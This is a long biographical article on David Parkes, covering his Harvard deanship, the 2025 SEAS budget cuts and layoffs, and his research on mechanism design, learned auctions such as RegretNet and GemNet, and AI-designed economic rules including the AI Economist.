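# David Parkes: founder of Harvard's EconCS group, dean, and researcher on AI and economics

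## Parkes's field and his offices at Harvard

David C. Parkes is a computer scientist who works where artificial intelligence meets economics. He is dean of the Harvard John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS) and George F. Colony Professor of Computer Science, and he founded Harvard's Economics and Computer Science research group (EconCS). He became dean on 15 October 2023, and Harvard University's *Parkes awarded the IJCAI-26 John McCarthy Award*, dated 7 September 2026, still names him as dean. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gives the award to mid-career researchers. According to Harvard SEAS's *David C. Parkes receives John McCarthy Award*, he won it for "foundational contributions to the interface of AI and economics".

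### Mechanism design

The economic half of that work is mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested participants produce a good overall outcome. Mechanism designers start with the outcome they want and look for rules that will lead to it, whereas much of economics studies how people behave under a market's existing rules.

Suppose a seller has one painting and wants it to go to whoever values it most. Ana values it at 10, Ben at 7 and Carl at 4, and each knows only their own figure. The seller could ask for sealed bids and charge the winner the amount they bid. But then Ana gains nothing by bidding 10, since she would pay what the painting is worth to her. She will bid less, by an amount that depends on her guess about the other bids. If she guesses badly and bids 6 while Ben bids 6.5, Ben gets the painting even though Ana values it more.

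In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, Ana wins, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead. She can't improve on this. If she bid 8, she would still win and pay 7, and if she bid 6, she would lose the painting. Ben could win only by bidding above 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. Carl would lose 6 by doing the same.

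The same argument works for any bidder who values the item at *v* and faces a highest rival bid of *p*. Winning is worth *v* − *p* to him whatever he bids, because his bid doesn't affect *p*. He wants to win when *v* is above *p* and lose when it is below, and bidding exactly *v* ensures both. Rules are called strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting what they want. This guarantee only covers a bidder who acts alone. For example, if Ana bribes Ben to stay at home, she gets the painting for 4.

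An auction is a small example of a multi-agent system, in which several decision-makers, human or artificial, affect one another's results. Parkes wrote his doctoral thesis on combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on packages of items as well as on single items. Packages are useful when, for example, an airline may want an airport landing slot only if it also gets a take-off slot an hour later. Ten items make 1,023 possible packages and thirty make more than a billion, so the best way to divide the items is hard to compute. It is also hard to find out what bidders want without asking them to price every package. Parkes's official biography, Harvard SEAS's *Office of the Dean*, also lists later work on settings where the participants and the resources change over time.

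### Professor and area dean

The dates and titles of Parkes's career come from Harvard's announcements and his own resume, Parkes (2026). The evidence on the disputes of his deanship is mostly independent reporting, above all by The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper. Harvard's account and the resume agree on the posts but not on every detail. Harvard said in its announcement of his deanship, the Harvard Gazette's *Parkes named dean of John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences*, that his course on algorithmic economics typically drew "upward of 200 students", but the enrolments in his resume range from 10 to 109.

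Parkes grew up in Cheshire, took a degree in engineering and computing at Oxford in 1995 and finished his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2001. He joined Harvard that July as an assistant professor. He became an associate professor in 2005 and a full professor, the rank that carries tenure there, in July 2008. That year he also won a teaching prize from the Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS), which includes SEAS. He has held the Colony chair since 2012. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, told a Harvard audience in 2022 that Parkes's AI class "almost convinced me not to drop out", according to Harvard Magazine's *Parkes Named Harvard Engineering and Applied Sciences Dean*.

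Parkes was Area Dean for Computer Science from July 2013 to June 2017. An area dean, now called an "area chair", heads one discipline at SEAS, much as a department chair does elsewhere. According to the current description in Harvard SEAS's *Leadership*, area chairs are responsible for their discipline's degree programme, mentoring faculty who do not yet have tenure, and overseeing searches, reviews and promotions. Madhu Sudan now holds the computer science post.

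Two projects from those years continued after Parkes left the office. One was the school's expansion into Allston, the Boston neighbourhood across the Charles River from Harvard's main campus in Cambridge. He co-chaired the FAS and SEAS committee that planned it, from autumn 2014 to summer 2020, and served on separate groups for Allston's transport and libraries. He was also one of three professors who helped design the new building there, the Science and Engineering Complex. SEAS expanded into it in 2020, but part of the faculty stayed in Cambridge, and the school was still split between the two sites when Parkes became dean.

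The other was a master's degree in data science. Parkes co-led the proposal from 2015 to 2017 and then co-chaired the programme until August 2022. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Deans of Arts and Engineering on Plans and Priorities* (2025) reported that the programme had become the most competitive of its kind in the country and almost as selective as Harvard College, but gave no admission figures.

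### The Data Science Initiative and the business programme

In March 2017, Parkes and Francesca Dominici became the founding co-directors of the Harvard Data Science Initiative, a university-wide programme linking computer scientists and statisticians with researchers in law, business, medicine and other fields. Much of the job is getting people from different schools to work together. When Harvard made Parkes dean, Claudine Gay, then the university's president, called him "an outstanding convener and connector".

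The Initiative also brought in money from Amazon Web Services. Parkes lists its AWS Impact Computing Project at $8.75 million for 2022 to 2025, more than three times the next largest item on his funding list, a $2.5 million gift for work on cryptography and society. The entry doesn't show how Amazon's money was spent.

From September 2017 he was also founding co-director, with Karim Lakhani, of the Harvard Business Analytics Program, a nine-month certificate course for mid-career professionals with teachers from the business school, SEAS and the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. Parkes taught in its quarterly course on data-driven marketing. He kept both directorships while on sabbatical in 2022–23 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

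He left both when he became dean in October 2023. Dominici was still the Initiative's director in May 2025, when the New England News Collaborative (2025) quoted her in a report on the termination of five federal health research grants.

### Dean of engineering

Hopi Hoekstra, dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS), announced Parkes's appointment as dean of the School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS) in an August 2023 letter (Harvard FAS, *New SEAS Dean*, 2023). Parkes succeeded Frank Doyle, who had left to become provost of Brown University. He is the fourth dean since SEAS became a school in 2007, the first computer scientist in the post and the first dean chosen from the school's own faculty.

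The dean of SEAS authorises faculty searches, directs and approves promotion reviews, leads financial and strategic planning, and coordinates fundraising. He also represents the school to the president, the provost and the other deans, and chairs its steering committee. Parkes also sits on the FAS committee on appointments and promotions and on the oversight committee of the Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre for research on natural and artificial intelligence.

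In 2023, in his first interview with The Harvard Crimson as dean, Parkes named AI and climate change as priorities and said the school was still working out a third, which turned out to be health engineering. He saw opportunities to hire in machine learning and said it was essential to teach and use the new AI tools "while being appropriately careful".

The Harvard Crimson interviewed several professors after Parkes's first semester as dean, and they praised his openness and his interest in other disciplines. Their public praise should be discounted somewhat because the dean controls their searches and promotions, and one of those quoted was an assistant professor. Eric Mazur, an applied physicist, gave a more concrete account. He said morale had been low because the Allston move had separated colleagues and left many feeling that they had no say in running the school. Parkes had responded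 by holding the steering committee's weekly meetings in Cambridge.

The larger problem was teaching capacity. In January 2025 Parkes told Harvard Magazine that one in seven FAS faculty members taught within SEAS, while one in four undergraduates was majoring in engineering. SEAS had made 15 faculty appointments since January 2023, seven of them after he took office, and it planned up to eight more. Three were joint appointments of junior machine-learning researchers with the Kempner Institute. Parkes said the competition for them had been extreme. He wanted more, and said there was "a lot more we need to be doing" to become a leader in the three priority areas. He also planned to review the engineering curriculum and create a new major in technology for energy and sustainability.

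Individual professors, meanwhile, appear to have brought AI into the school's teaching. They have turned to companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for technical support in their courses, according to a summary on *SEAS*, The Harvard Crimson's running page on the school. *Taming the Duck, for starters* (Larkin, 2026) reports that CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, has an AI tutor, which David Malan, who teaches the course, considers a net positive. Neither account credits the dean with these developments.

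### The money runs short

Four months after the magazine interview, the Trump administration cut off most federal grants to Harvard. Sundar, a reporter for the Crimson, counted more than 100 researchers who received grant termination notices on one day in May 2025. In *FAS Research Continuity Support* (2025), FAS promised to cover the costs of the cancelled projects until the end of June and left SEAS to write guidance for its own faculty. In September a judge ruled that the government had violated the university's right to free speech, and some of the funding resumed.

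The school still had a budget gap after the ruling, and on 9 October 2025 Parkes told his staff by email that he was laying some of them off and restructuring several offices. "We cannot bridge the budgetary gap without reducing our workforce," he wrote. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences Lays Off 25% of HUCTW* (2025) reported his reasons: the federal tax on Harvard's endowment income was going up, he expected the government to pay a lower rate for indirect costs (overheads such as buildings and administration that it reimburses on top of a research grant), and the allocation of research funding was changing. He added that SEAS had faced "significant financial challenges for years". He was also saving money by freezing pay rises, pausing non-essential building projects, and renting less space.

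The endowment tax rate was rising from 1.4 percent to 8 percent, according to Harvard FAS's *Updates on FAS Finances and Workforce Planning* (2025), which projected a structural deficit for FAS of about $350 million, some 20 percent of its annual operating budget. At SEAS, sponsored support, most of it federal, made up 37 percent of operating revenue, according to a wire story in NDTV, *Harvard University To Lay Off School Staff Amid "Enormous" Pressure*. Kalvin Frank, a mechanical engineering student writing in The Harvard Independent, put that share at 33 percent for the 2025 fiscal year, with another 41 percent coming from the endowment. By his figures, about three quarters of the school's income came from the two sources Parkes was worried about, though companies and foundations supply some of the sponsored money.

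The school would not say how many people lost their jobs. The Boston Globe, citing an unnamed source, reported about 40. For *Harvard Lays Off Student Advisers and Lecturers in SEAS Cuts*, Patel and Sundar (2025) obtained a document that the school had to give its employees by law. It showed roughly 35 layoffs, or about 15 percent of all staff. A later Crimson article implied 30. The document is the best evidence of the three. The "25 percent" in many headlines refers only to staff represented by the Harvard Union of Clerical and Technical Workers, and the Crimson corrected an early version of its story that had applied the figure to the whole staff.

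The union told its members that no Harvard school had made so large a cut in decades, and that other units were cutting at most a third as deeply. It also said administrators "were unable or unwilling" to provide deficit estimates when asked. Part of this complaint seems fair, because Parkes listed the pressures in his email without estimating the deficit, and the lower overhead rate was still only expected. But Congress had already passed the tax increase. The courts had restored Harvard's grants, but Parkes argued in a public statement that federal policy towards research universities had changed permanently, and that the return of existing grants would not reverse this.

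In August 2026 Harvard FAS announced in *Closing a Difficult Chapter and Looking Ahead* (2026) that it was eliminating 165 staff positions, about 10 percent of roles in the units concerned. The 15 percent cut at SEAS no longer looks three times as large as any other school's, although the two percentages have different bases.

### Advisers and laboratories

Students objected most to the loss of particular people. Nearly a dozen of the eliminated positions directly supported students, and Patel and Sundar thought these were the first of Harvard's cost-cutting measures to affect staff who work with undergraduates. Two of the positions belonged to lecturers who were also the main advisers in small concentrations: Christopher Lombardo in electrical engineering and Bryan Yoon in environmental science and engineering. Lombardo said that the layoffs "run counter to the mission of SEAS and Harvard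 College". He had built a course around student projects on clean water in Kenya and the Dominican Republic, and he doubted it would continue without him.

More than 40 current and former students then wrote to Parkes and to Lene Hau, the academic dean for education, asking them to rehire Yoon. *Students, Alumni Urge Harvard SEAS To Reinstate Environmental Science and Engineering ADUS* (Dragoi and Vijeyasingam, 2025) quoted their claim that other faculty in the concentration were "habitually absent" from its events and advising. A spokesperson replied that faculty would take over the advising after training, as they already did in computer science and applied mathematics, two of the school's largest concentrations. That arrangement works only if the professors show up, which the students disputed. Marko Loncar, a professor of electrical engineering, agreed with the students that the job is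 difficult, because few people know the Harvard catalogue well enough to tell a student which mathematics course to take.

By March 2026 the effects had reached the laboratories. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2026) excerpts a Crimson article based on interviews with around a dozen students and staff. Mady Corrigan, a doctoral student in materials science and mechanical engineering, was spending a significant part of her time repairing equipment because her lab had lost both its technician and its manager. A dozen interviews are too few to measure the damage across the school, but they describe losses that a budget would miss, since the hours a doctoral student spends on repairs aren't recorded as an expense.

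Frank complained in the Independent that Harvard had spent $1 billion on the Science and Engineering Complex and was putting $750 million into a commercial research campus next door while the school ran short of people to teach and support its students. His best example is from August 2025, before Parkes cut any staff. The introductory mechanical engineering course, which students in that track had to take, suddenly capped enrolment at 30, although the class of 2022 had included 84 mechanical engineers. So the school was already turning students away because of the teaching shortage Parkes had described in January.

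The school has also made smaller cuts. It stopped sponsoring two conferences, the Grace Hopper Celebration for women in technology and the Tapia conference on diversity in computing, and it is phasing out concurrent master's degrees in three engineering programmes. It wants to bring in at least $1 million more a year from professional education by 2030, a small amount compared with its losses. In a larger effort, Harvard FAS and SEAS launched a drive in February 2026 to raise money for Ph.D. fellowships, with $50 million in matching funds from alumni already secured (*Welcome Back*, 2026).

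## The EconCS group: its people and its research

Harvard credits Parkes with founding EconCS but gives no year. He probably started it soon after he arrived in July 2001. Two of his doctoral students, Adam Juda and Chaki Ng, began that September, and the following spring he launched a graduate course on topics spanning computer science and economics. He explained why he combined the two fields in the Harvard Gazette's *Inside electronic commerce* (2010): "The Internet itself is at once a computational system and an economic system," and a designer has to understand both. For example, a file-sharing network, which he studied in the 2000s, can have flawless software and still fail if everyone downloads and nobody uploads.

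The Harvard EconCS Group's page lists five faculty members and no director: Parkes, Yiling Chen, Milind Tambe, Ariel Procaccia and Yannai Gonczarowski, who holds a joint post in economics and computer science. The page's student list is several years old, so the faculty list may be out of date too. Foresight Institute's profile *Ariel Procaccia* confirms that he belongs to the group and says he is also a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs. He works on voting and fair division, and Tambe's students have helped move the group's research further from auctions. The group now lists political science and public health within its scope.

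The best guide to the group's funding is the list of grants in Parkes's resume, which omits any money his colleagues raised. Until 2018 his most regular funder was the National Science Foundation, which gave him six research grants totaling $2.9 million, including a $599,000 early-career award and $999,977 for work on crowdsourcing. The Federal Aviation Administration paid $120,000 for research on auctioning airport slots. His larger grants since then have come from other funders. Parkes lists nearly $2 million from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for mechanism design in changing environments (2019–22), and $1.17 million from Tata Communications for deep learning in econometrics (2018–22). Two smaller grants, $140,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation and $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute, paid for work on how AI systems behave towards one another.

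### Students and postdocs

Parkes's resume lists 42 past doctoral students. One, Hugh Zhang, left for the data company Scale AI before finishing, and the other 41 had finished or were due to finish by November 2026. The resume also lists 33 postdocs, one of whom is still at Harvard.

| First position | Doctoral students | Postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 19 | 22 |
| Technology company | 14 | 8 |
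| Other company | 4 | 0 |
| AI safety post | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed, unclear or none listed | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 33 |

Both entries under AI safety are for Eric Mibuari. He finished his doctorate in May 2024, stayed on as a postdoc until July 2025 and then became an AI safety research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. These figures are based on job titles, so they would miss safety work done under another title. Matthias Gerstgrasser, for example, went to OpenAI as a "researcher and engineer", which doesn't show whether his job involved safety.

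Eighteen of the group's postdocs went straight into faculty posts, compared with six of its doctoral students. The eighteen include Procaccia, who was at Harvard from 2009 to 2011, taught at Carnegie Mellon and then returned to Harvard as a professor. The six include Sven Seuken at Zurich and Katy Milkman at the Wharton School. Other doctoral students became faculty after a postdoc. Google was the first employer of five of the former postdocs and doctoral students.

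It is hard to tell from this how much Parkes contributed. Harvard attracts students who would probably have done well under another adviser, and he shared the advising of many of them. He names a co-adviser for 18 of the 41, and Harvard EconCS Group's *People*, an older page, lists co-advisers for two more. It also lists Max Bazerman as Milkman's primary adviser and Parkes as her secondary one. James Zou, now one of the best-known former students, wrote his thesis on genome biology. At least thirteen postdocs held fellowships from a Harvard research centre, so Parkes may not have been the only one choosing them.

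Some better evidence is the school's McDonald award for mentoring, which he received in 2011–12 and which Harvard Magazine reported. Several people also kept working with him long after they needed to. Paul Dütting visited as a doctoral student in 2010 and later became the first author of the group's central paper on learned auctions. Seuken was still writing papers with Parkes in 2025, fourteen years after his doctorate.

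### Packages, and bidders who come and go

Parkes's doctoral thesis, *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2001), was about auctions that proceed in rounds. In a typical design, the auctioneer announces prices for packages, and each bidder asks for the packages they like best at those prices. If the requests clash, the auctioneer raises prices on packages that the losing bidders wanted and asks again. This saves bidders a good deal of work, because an airline that could never afford a package of twenty landing slots doesn't have to calculate what the package is worth to it.

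According to Harvard SEAS's *Computer scientist David C. Parkes has been appointed tenure* (2008), his iBundle was the first ascending-price auction for packages to reach the best allocation "under a reasonable bidding model". That model assumes, roughly, that bidders ask in each round for what they really want most at the current prices, but a clever bidder may prefer to hold back.

These auctions also assume that everyone turns up at the start. By 2003 Parkes was giving talks on how to price wireless internet in a Starbucks, where customers come and go and the seller must decide whom to serve without knowing who will walk in next. A simple version of this is the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer does best by rejecting the first few and then hiring the next one who is better than all of them.

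An auctioneer who copies this rule gives bidders a reason to lie about when they arrived. Suppose the seller of a painting watches the first few bidders, then sells it to the first newcomer who beats the best bid so far, at the price of that earlier bid. Ana, who came early and values the painting most, can win only if she hides until the watching is over. This kind of lie doesn't arise in ordinary auctions. One remedy is to sell to the highest bidder so far when the watching period ends, at the second-highest bid, if she is still there. If Ana hid, she would pay at least that much and might lose the painting to someone else, so she may as well be honest.

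Parkes, Mohammad Hajiaghayi and Robert Kleinberg studied auctions of this kind in *Adaptive limited-supply online auctions* (2004). Parkes also combined mechanism design with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. The award citation in ACM SIGAI's *David Parkes (2017 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024) calls that synthesis "influential".

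### Auctions as neural networks

In all this work, a person thought of a rule and then proved that it had good properties. That method has had limited success with the basic problem of finding the strategyproof auction that earns the seller the most money. Roger Myerson solved it for a single item in 1981, but theorists still had no complete solution for two bidders and two items when Dütting, Feng and colleagues studied it in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017).

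They let a computer look for the rule instead. This approach, which Parkes and his co-authors call differentiable economics, consists of writing economic rules as neural networks and improving them by gradient-based training. Their design, RegretNet, has two networks, and both take all the bids as input. In the simplest case, where a package is worth the sum of its items, they work like this:

- The allocation network gives the probability that each bidder gets each item. It includes a dummy bidder for items that stay unsold, so the probabilities for the real bidders never add up to more than one.
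- The payment network gives each bidder a fraction between 0 and 1. The bidder pays that fraction of what they bid for their expected share of the items, so an honest bidder never pays more than the share is worth to them.

A network that simply tried to raise revenue would set every fraction close to 1, and bidders would respond by bidding less. Dütting and colleagues therefore measure how much a bidder could gain by lying. The expected regret of bidder *i* is

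rgtᵢ(w) = E[ max over vᵢ′ of uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ]

Here vᵢ is the bidder's true valuation, vᵢ′ is any report they might make instead, v₋ᵢ is what the other bidders report, and w stands for the networks' weights. The utility uᵢ is the true value of what the bidder gets, minus the payment. The first term is the bidder's utility from the best possible lie, and the second is their utility from bidding truthfully. E is the average over valuations drawn from a distribution the seller is assumed to know.

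Suppose Ana and Ben, who value the painting at 10 and 7, bid truthfully in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. Ana earns nothing, but she could have earned almost 3 by bidding just above 7, so her regret is almost 3. Ben can't win at a profit, so his regret is zero. Expected regret is the average over all the values the bidders might have. If both values fall at random between 0 and 1, a bidder has the higher one half the time, and the average gap is then a third, so each bidder's expected regret is one sixth, compared with zero in a second-price auction.

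The training problem is to maximise expected revenue while keeping every bidder's expected regret at zero. The computer draws a batch of valuations and searches for each bidder's most profitable false bid, repeatedly adjusting the bid to increase the bidder's utility. It then adjusts the networks to raise revenue and lower regret. The penalty on regret keeps growing as long as regret remains. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) points out that the trade-off between revenue and regret depends on the initial penalties and how fast they grow, both of which the researcher has to choose.

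RegretNet recovered essentially all the known optimal auctions for several items, with almost the same revenue and very little regret. It also produced auctions for five bidders and ten items, far beyond anything theorists had solved, with more revenue than the strong baselines. On a problem with two bidders and three items, RegretNet took just over nine hours and found an auction with lower regret than linear programming, an older method that took 69 hours even with values rounded to five levels.

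### From low regret to none

Low measured regret doesn't prove that an auction is strategyproof. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) objects that RegretNet's auctions are only approximately strategyproof and that their regret can only be measured empirically. The measurement can understate the incentive to lie in at least two ways. Average regret can be close to zero even if a few bidders could gain a lot by lying. The search for the best lie may also get stuck on a mediocre one, making measured regret lower than true regret. Dütting and colleagues did prove that regret on a large enough training sample will be close to regret on fresh valuations, but their theorem assumes that the best lie is known.

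The alternative in the 2022 paper was to train only within the affine maximisers, a family of auctions that are always strategyproof. These generalise the second-price auction by giving some bidders more weight and some outcomes a bonus. But the best auction may not belong to this family.

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) achieves exact strategyproofness without that restriction. It uses an old result that any strategyproof auction is equivalent to offering each bidder a menu of packages and prices and giving them the option that is best for them. The menu may depend on the other bids but not on the bidder's own. In the second-price auction, Ana's menu is the painting for 7 or nothing for free, and Ben's is the painting for 10 or nothing for free. Bidders can't change their own menus by lying, so a lie can't get them a better choice than the truth would.

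But two bidders may choose the same item. If a network prices the painting at 6 for both Ana and Ben, they will both want it. The auctioneer can't just toss a coin, because what Ana gets would then depend on Ben's choice, which depends on a menu that her own bid helped to set. She might then gain by bidding differently.

GemNet deals with this in two stages. During training, it penalises menus that lead bidders to over-claim an item. Afterwards, it goes through a grid of possible valuations and makes the smallest price changes that stop bidders' choices from clashing. A solution always exists, because prices can rise until a bidder prefers to take nothing. To cover valuations between grid points, Wang and colleagues calculate how fast the network's menus can change and add a safety margin large enough to rule out clashes there too. They prove that the result is exactly strategyproof. They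 also found shortcuts that make the calculation practical. With two bidders and two items, these cut the number of yes-or-no variables in each problem from 548,866 to 28 on average.

In tests with up to eight bidders and ten items, GemNet earned more than the affine maximisers in every setting and slightly less than RegretNet. The comparison with RegretNet favours RegretNet, because its revenue figures assume honest bids, which its rules don't quite guarantee. GemNet was also the only deep learning method to recover what Wang and colleagues believed was the only known exact solution for an auction with several bidders and several items.

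GemNet's main limit is that it handles only bidders who value a package at the sum of its items and bidders who want only one item. An airline that wants a landing slot only if it also gets a take-off slot is neither, so GemNet can't yet handle the auctions that Parkes wrote his thesis about. Like RegretNet, it also requires knowledge of the distribution of bidders' values. Tonghan Wang's dissertation, which Parkes and Tambe supervised, won the 2025 prize for the best thesis on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, according to IFAAMAS's *Awards*.

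### Helping people say what they want

Even a strategyproof auction assumes that people know what the items are worth to them and can say so. "Humans are not the rational economic actors we like to theorize about," Parkes told the Harvard Gazette in 2010, and he wanted markets that were easier to take part in.

Business schools face this problem when they allocate places in popular courses. They don't let students pay for places, and how much a student wants one course may depend on which others they get. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) describes the leading system, Course Match, which Wharton adopted. Students score each course from 0 to 100 and can then adjust the combined score of any pair by −200 to 200. For example, a student might give two finance courses 70 and 60 but enter −50 for the pair because they overlap, which makes the two together worth 80. Twenty-five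 courses make 300 pairs, and few students are likely to work through them all.

In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried giving this work to a language model. The student describes their preferences once, in ordinary words, and the model then answers detailed questions about schedules on their behalf. In their course allocation experiments, this raised the total value of the schedules to the students by up to 20 percent.

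The model may misunderstand a student. Soumalias and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which language models standing in for people matched their interview responses with 85 percent accuracy. Choosing courses is a different task, but a similar error rate could put students in the wrong class, and good incentives wouldn't protect them. Soumalias's coauthors include Seuken, two of Parkes's doctoral students at the time, and Michael Curry, a former postdoc who was also first author of the 2022 paper criticising RegretNet.

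### The 2026 awards

Parkes won the John McCarthy Award, as Tambe had before him. Harvard SEAS quotes the citation as recognising him for mechanisms that "ensure efficiency, fairness, and incentive alignment in high-stakes multi-agent environments". The word "ensure" fits GemNet's effect on incentives but is too strong for RegretNet's.

His other prize that year was the Test of Time award from SIGecom, the computing society ACM's special interest group on economics and computation. SIGecom gave it jointly to the 2004 paper on online auctions and a 2007 paper by Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Tuomas Sandholm. In July 2026, Parkes gave a plenary talk in Rome on how the secretary problem and related problems led to auctions for bidders who arrive and leave at different times.

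## DeepMind and other work for industry

Parkes has worked with companies for about as long as he has studied auctions. He was an intern at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1997 and at IBM's in Hawthorne, New York, in 2000. In 2001, the year he joined Harvard, he began advising CombineNet, an auction software company. He was a visiting researcher at Microsoft throughout 2012 and went to DeepMind in 2022.

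### The year at DeepMind

Parkes's resume lists him as a senior research scientist in London from July 2022 to July 2023. On his homepage, he called the year a sabbatical "working on AI and economics", and a speaker's biography from the Frankfurt School, a German business school, also describes him as on sabbatical. None of the three sources describes the job as part-time. He taught no computer science course at Harvard that year, but he continued his marketing course for business students, his roles at four start-ups and, until January 2023, some consulting for the blockchain company Chainlink. These commitments don't show that the post was part-time, since he could have combined them with a full-time job.

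The resume shows no post at DeepMind after July 2023, and Parkes became dean that October. But his papers with DeepMind researchers kept appearing, including one in *Science* in 2024 on using AI to find common ground in democratic deliberation. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) lists him under both Google DeepMind and Harvard. The journal received it in November 2023, four months after he left. The paper's competing-interest statement names seven of the nine authors as employees and shareholders, but not Parkes, so the DeepMind affiliation probably records where he did the work. The note on contributions credits all nine equally with writing the paper, so it doesn't show which ideas were his.

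### Rules that win votes

*Deep mechanism design*, a review by Tacchetti and colleagues, proposes training neural networks to find rules for taxing, sharing and cooperating that real people prefer. The proposal goes well beyond the learned auctions of Parkes's own group, where RegretNet is trained to find rules that raise the most money from bidders who act rationally.

Their main example comes from *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), which Parkes does not list among his own publications. Four players get some coins each round, and each decides how many to put into a common fund. The organisers multiply the fund and pay it back out. If they double it and share it equally, each coin contributed becomes two, but the player who contributed it gets back only half a coin. People soon notice this and stop contributing.

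Paying players in proportion to what they put in solves that problem, because each coin a player contributes now comes back as two. But it also widens the gap between rich and poor players. In the harder versions of the game, one player had 10 coins a round and the other three had as few as 2. If the poorer players have 2 coins each and everyone contributes everything, the rich player ends up with 20 coins and the others with 4 each, so the gap grows from 8 coins to 16. The three poorer players, who have most of the votes, tend to dislike this rule.

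The researchers trained a network to choose the payouts, using votes as its reward. People played one game under the network's rule and one under a rival rule, then voted for the one they preferred. The rule it learned paid people according to the fraction of their coins they gave, so 4 coins out of 5 counted as much as 8 out of 10. It also withheld money from players who gave only a small fraction, which pushed them to contribute at least half. New groups of players preferred it to the researchers' own rules and to payouts chosen by people who took the network's place.

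A network needs far more practice games than people can play. The researchers therefore recorded people playing under simpler rules, trained other networks to imitate how they played and voted, and tuned the payout rule on the imitations. But people may behave differently under the new rule, and that behaviour can't be recorded until the rule exists. To address this, a later project started from random payouts and repeated the whole cycle with new players. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. The approach has also worked in another game, where players draw on a shared resource that can run out. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025) reports that a learned rule gave new groups higher and more equal returns than the standard rules did.

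None of these rules comes with the guarantee that GemNet gives bidders. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that a determined player might disrupt a learned rule, and that people who know a network is learning from them might play falsely to influence the result. They also worry that majority voting can override a minority with a legitimate complaint. The game has only one rich player, who is always in the minority. People also need to be able to understand a public rule. The payout network's designers gave it no memory, partly to keep its rule simple enough to describe, but a more powerful network might be impossible to explain. Tacchetti and colleagues say the field is largely "at a proof-of-concept stage" and not ready for decisions about wealth or public health.

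### The AI Economist

They also criticise an earlier project that Parkes had worked on. From October 2019 to September 2020 he consulted for Salesforce AI Research, part of the business software company, where a team was building a simulated economy to design taxes. The team said in Brink's *Can AI Build a Tax System That Supports Equality?* that it had "enlisted the help of experts" such as Parkes.

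*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) lists Parkes under both Salesforce and Harvard. Stephan Zheng and Richard Socher conceived and directed the project, and Zheng and Alexander Trott built the simulator. Parkes helped to develop the theory, analyse the results and draft the paper.

The simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Learning happens at two levels. Each worker learns to earn as much as possible after tax without working too hard. Above them, a planner learns to set the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. In one version, the planner tries to maximise

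equality × productivity, where equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

Here N is the number of workers and Gini is a standard index of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. Productivity is total income. An economy that earns 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.6 therefore scores 600, the same as one that earns 800 coins with an equality of 0.75.

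Training the planner and workers together is unstable, because each change in taxes changes what the workers should do, and each change in the workers' behavior changes what taxes the planner should set. If taxes are high too early, workers that have barely learned to earn learn to do nothing instead. Zheng and colleagues trained the workers for 50 million steps without taxes, then gradually introduced taxes during another billion steps. At first they made the planner set nearly random rates, so that the workers learned to respond to many kinds of tax.

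Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of *The AI Economist*, compared the planner with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how much people cut their earnings when taxes rise. In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as the formula. In the building game it did better:

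| Gain over the Saez formula | Four workers | Ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Workers' total welfare, weighted towards the poor | 8% | 2% |

The 2020 version had reported a gain of 16 percent on the first measure. The gains came about partly because Saez's formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others, which isn't true in the game. When the tax on high incomes went up, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers, who sold them, earned less. Zheng and colleagues gave the formula a fair chance by trying many estimates of how strongly people respond to taxes and using the one that worked best, but Saez hadn't designed it for this kind of economy.

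Blake LeBaron, an economist at Brandeis University, said that four simulated workers were too few to represent a real economy, according to *Taxation With Vector Representation*. The team planned to increase the number to 100, but the building game in the 2022 paper still had at most ten. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* objects that the workers are "preternaturally rational" and that an economy of wood, stone and houses is too simple to produce realistic behaviour. But it finds the workers more promising than the planner. Existing tax models can adjust thousands of details of the tax code but include few of the ways people might respond. The simulated workers discovered one such response themselves, shifting income between years to pay less tax.

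The best evidence on this objection comes from the 2020 paper, for which the team paid people online to play the workers. With human players, the planner's taxes lost their 16 percent advantage over Saez's formula and did only about as well on equality and productivity, although they did better on the measure weighted towards the poor.

The taxes were also odd. Tacchetti and colleagues, including Parkes, point out that the original study produced rates above 50 percent at every income and up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. In the 2022 version with four workers, the highest rates fell on middle incomes instead. Zheng and colleagues found that taxes were similar across repeated runs in the same simulated world but differed between worlds, and they took this as evidence that the method adapts well. It also means that before using the method, a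 government would have to know which simulated world resembled its own country.

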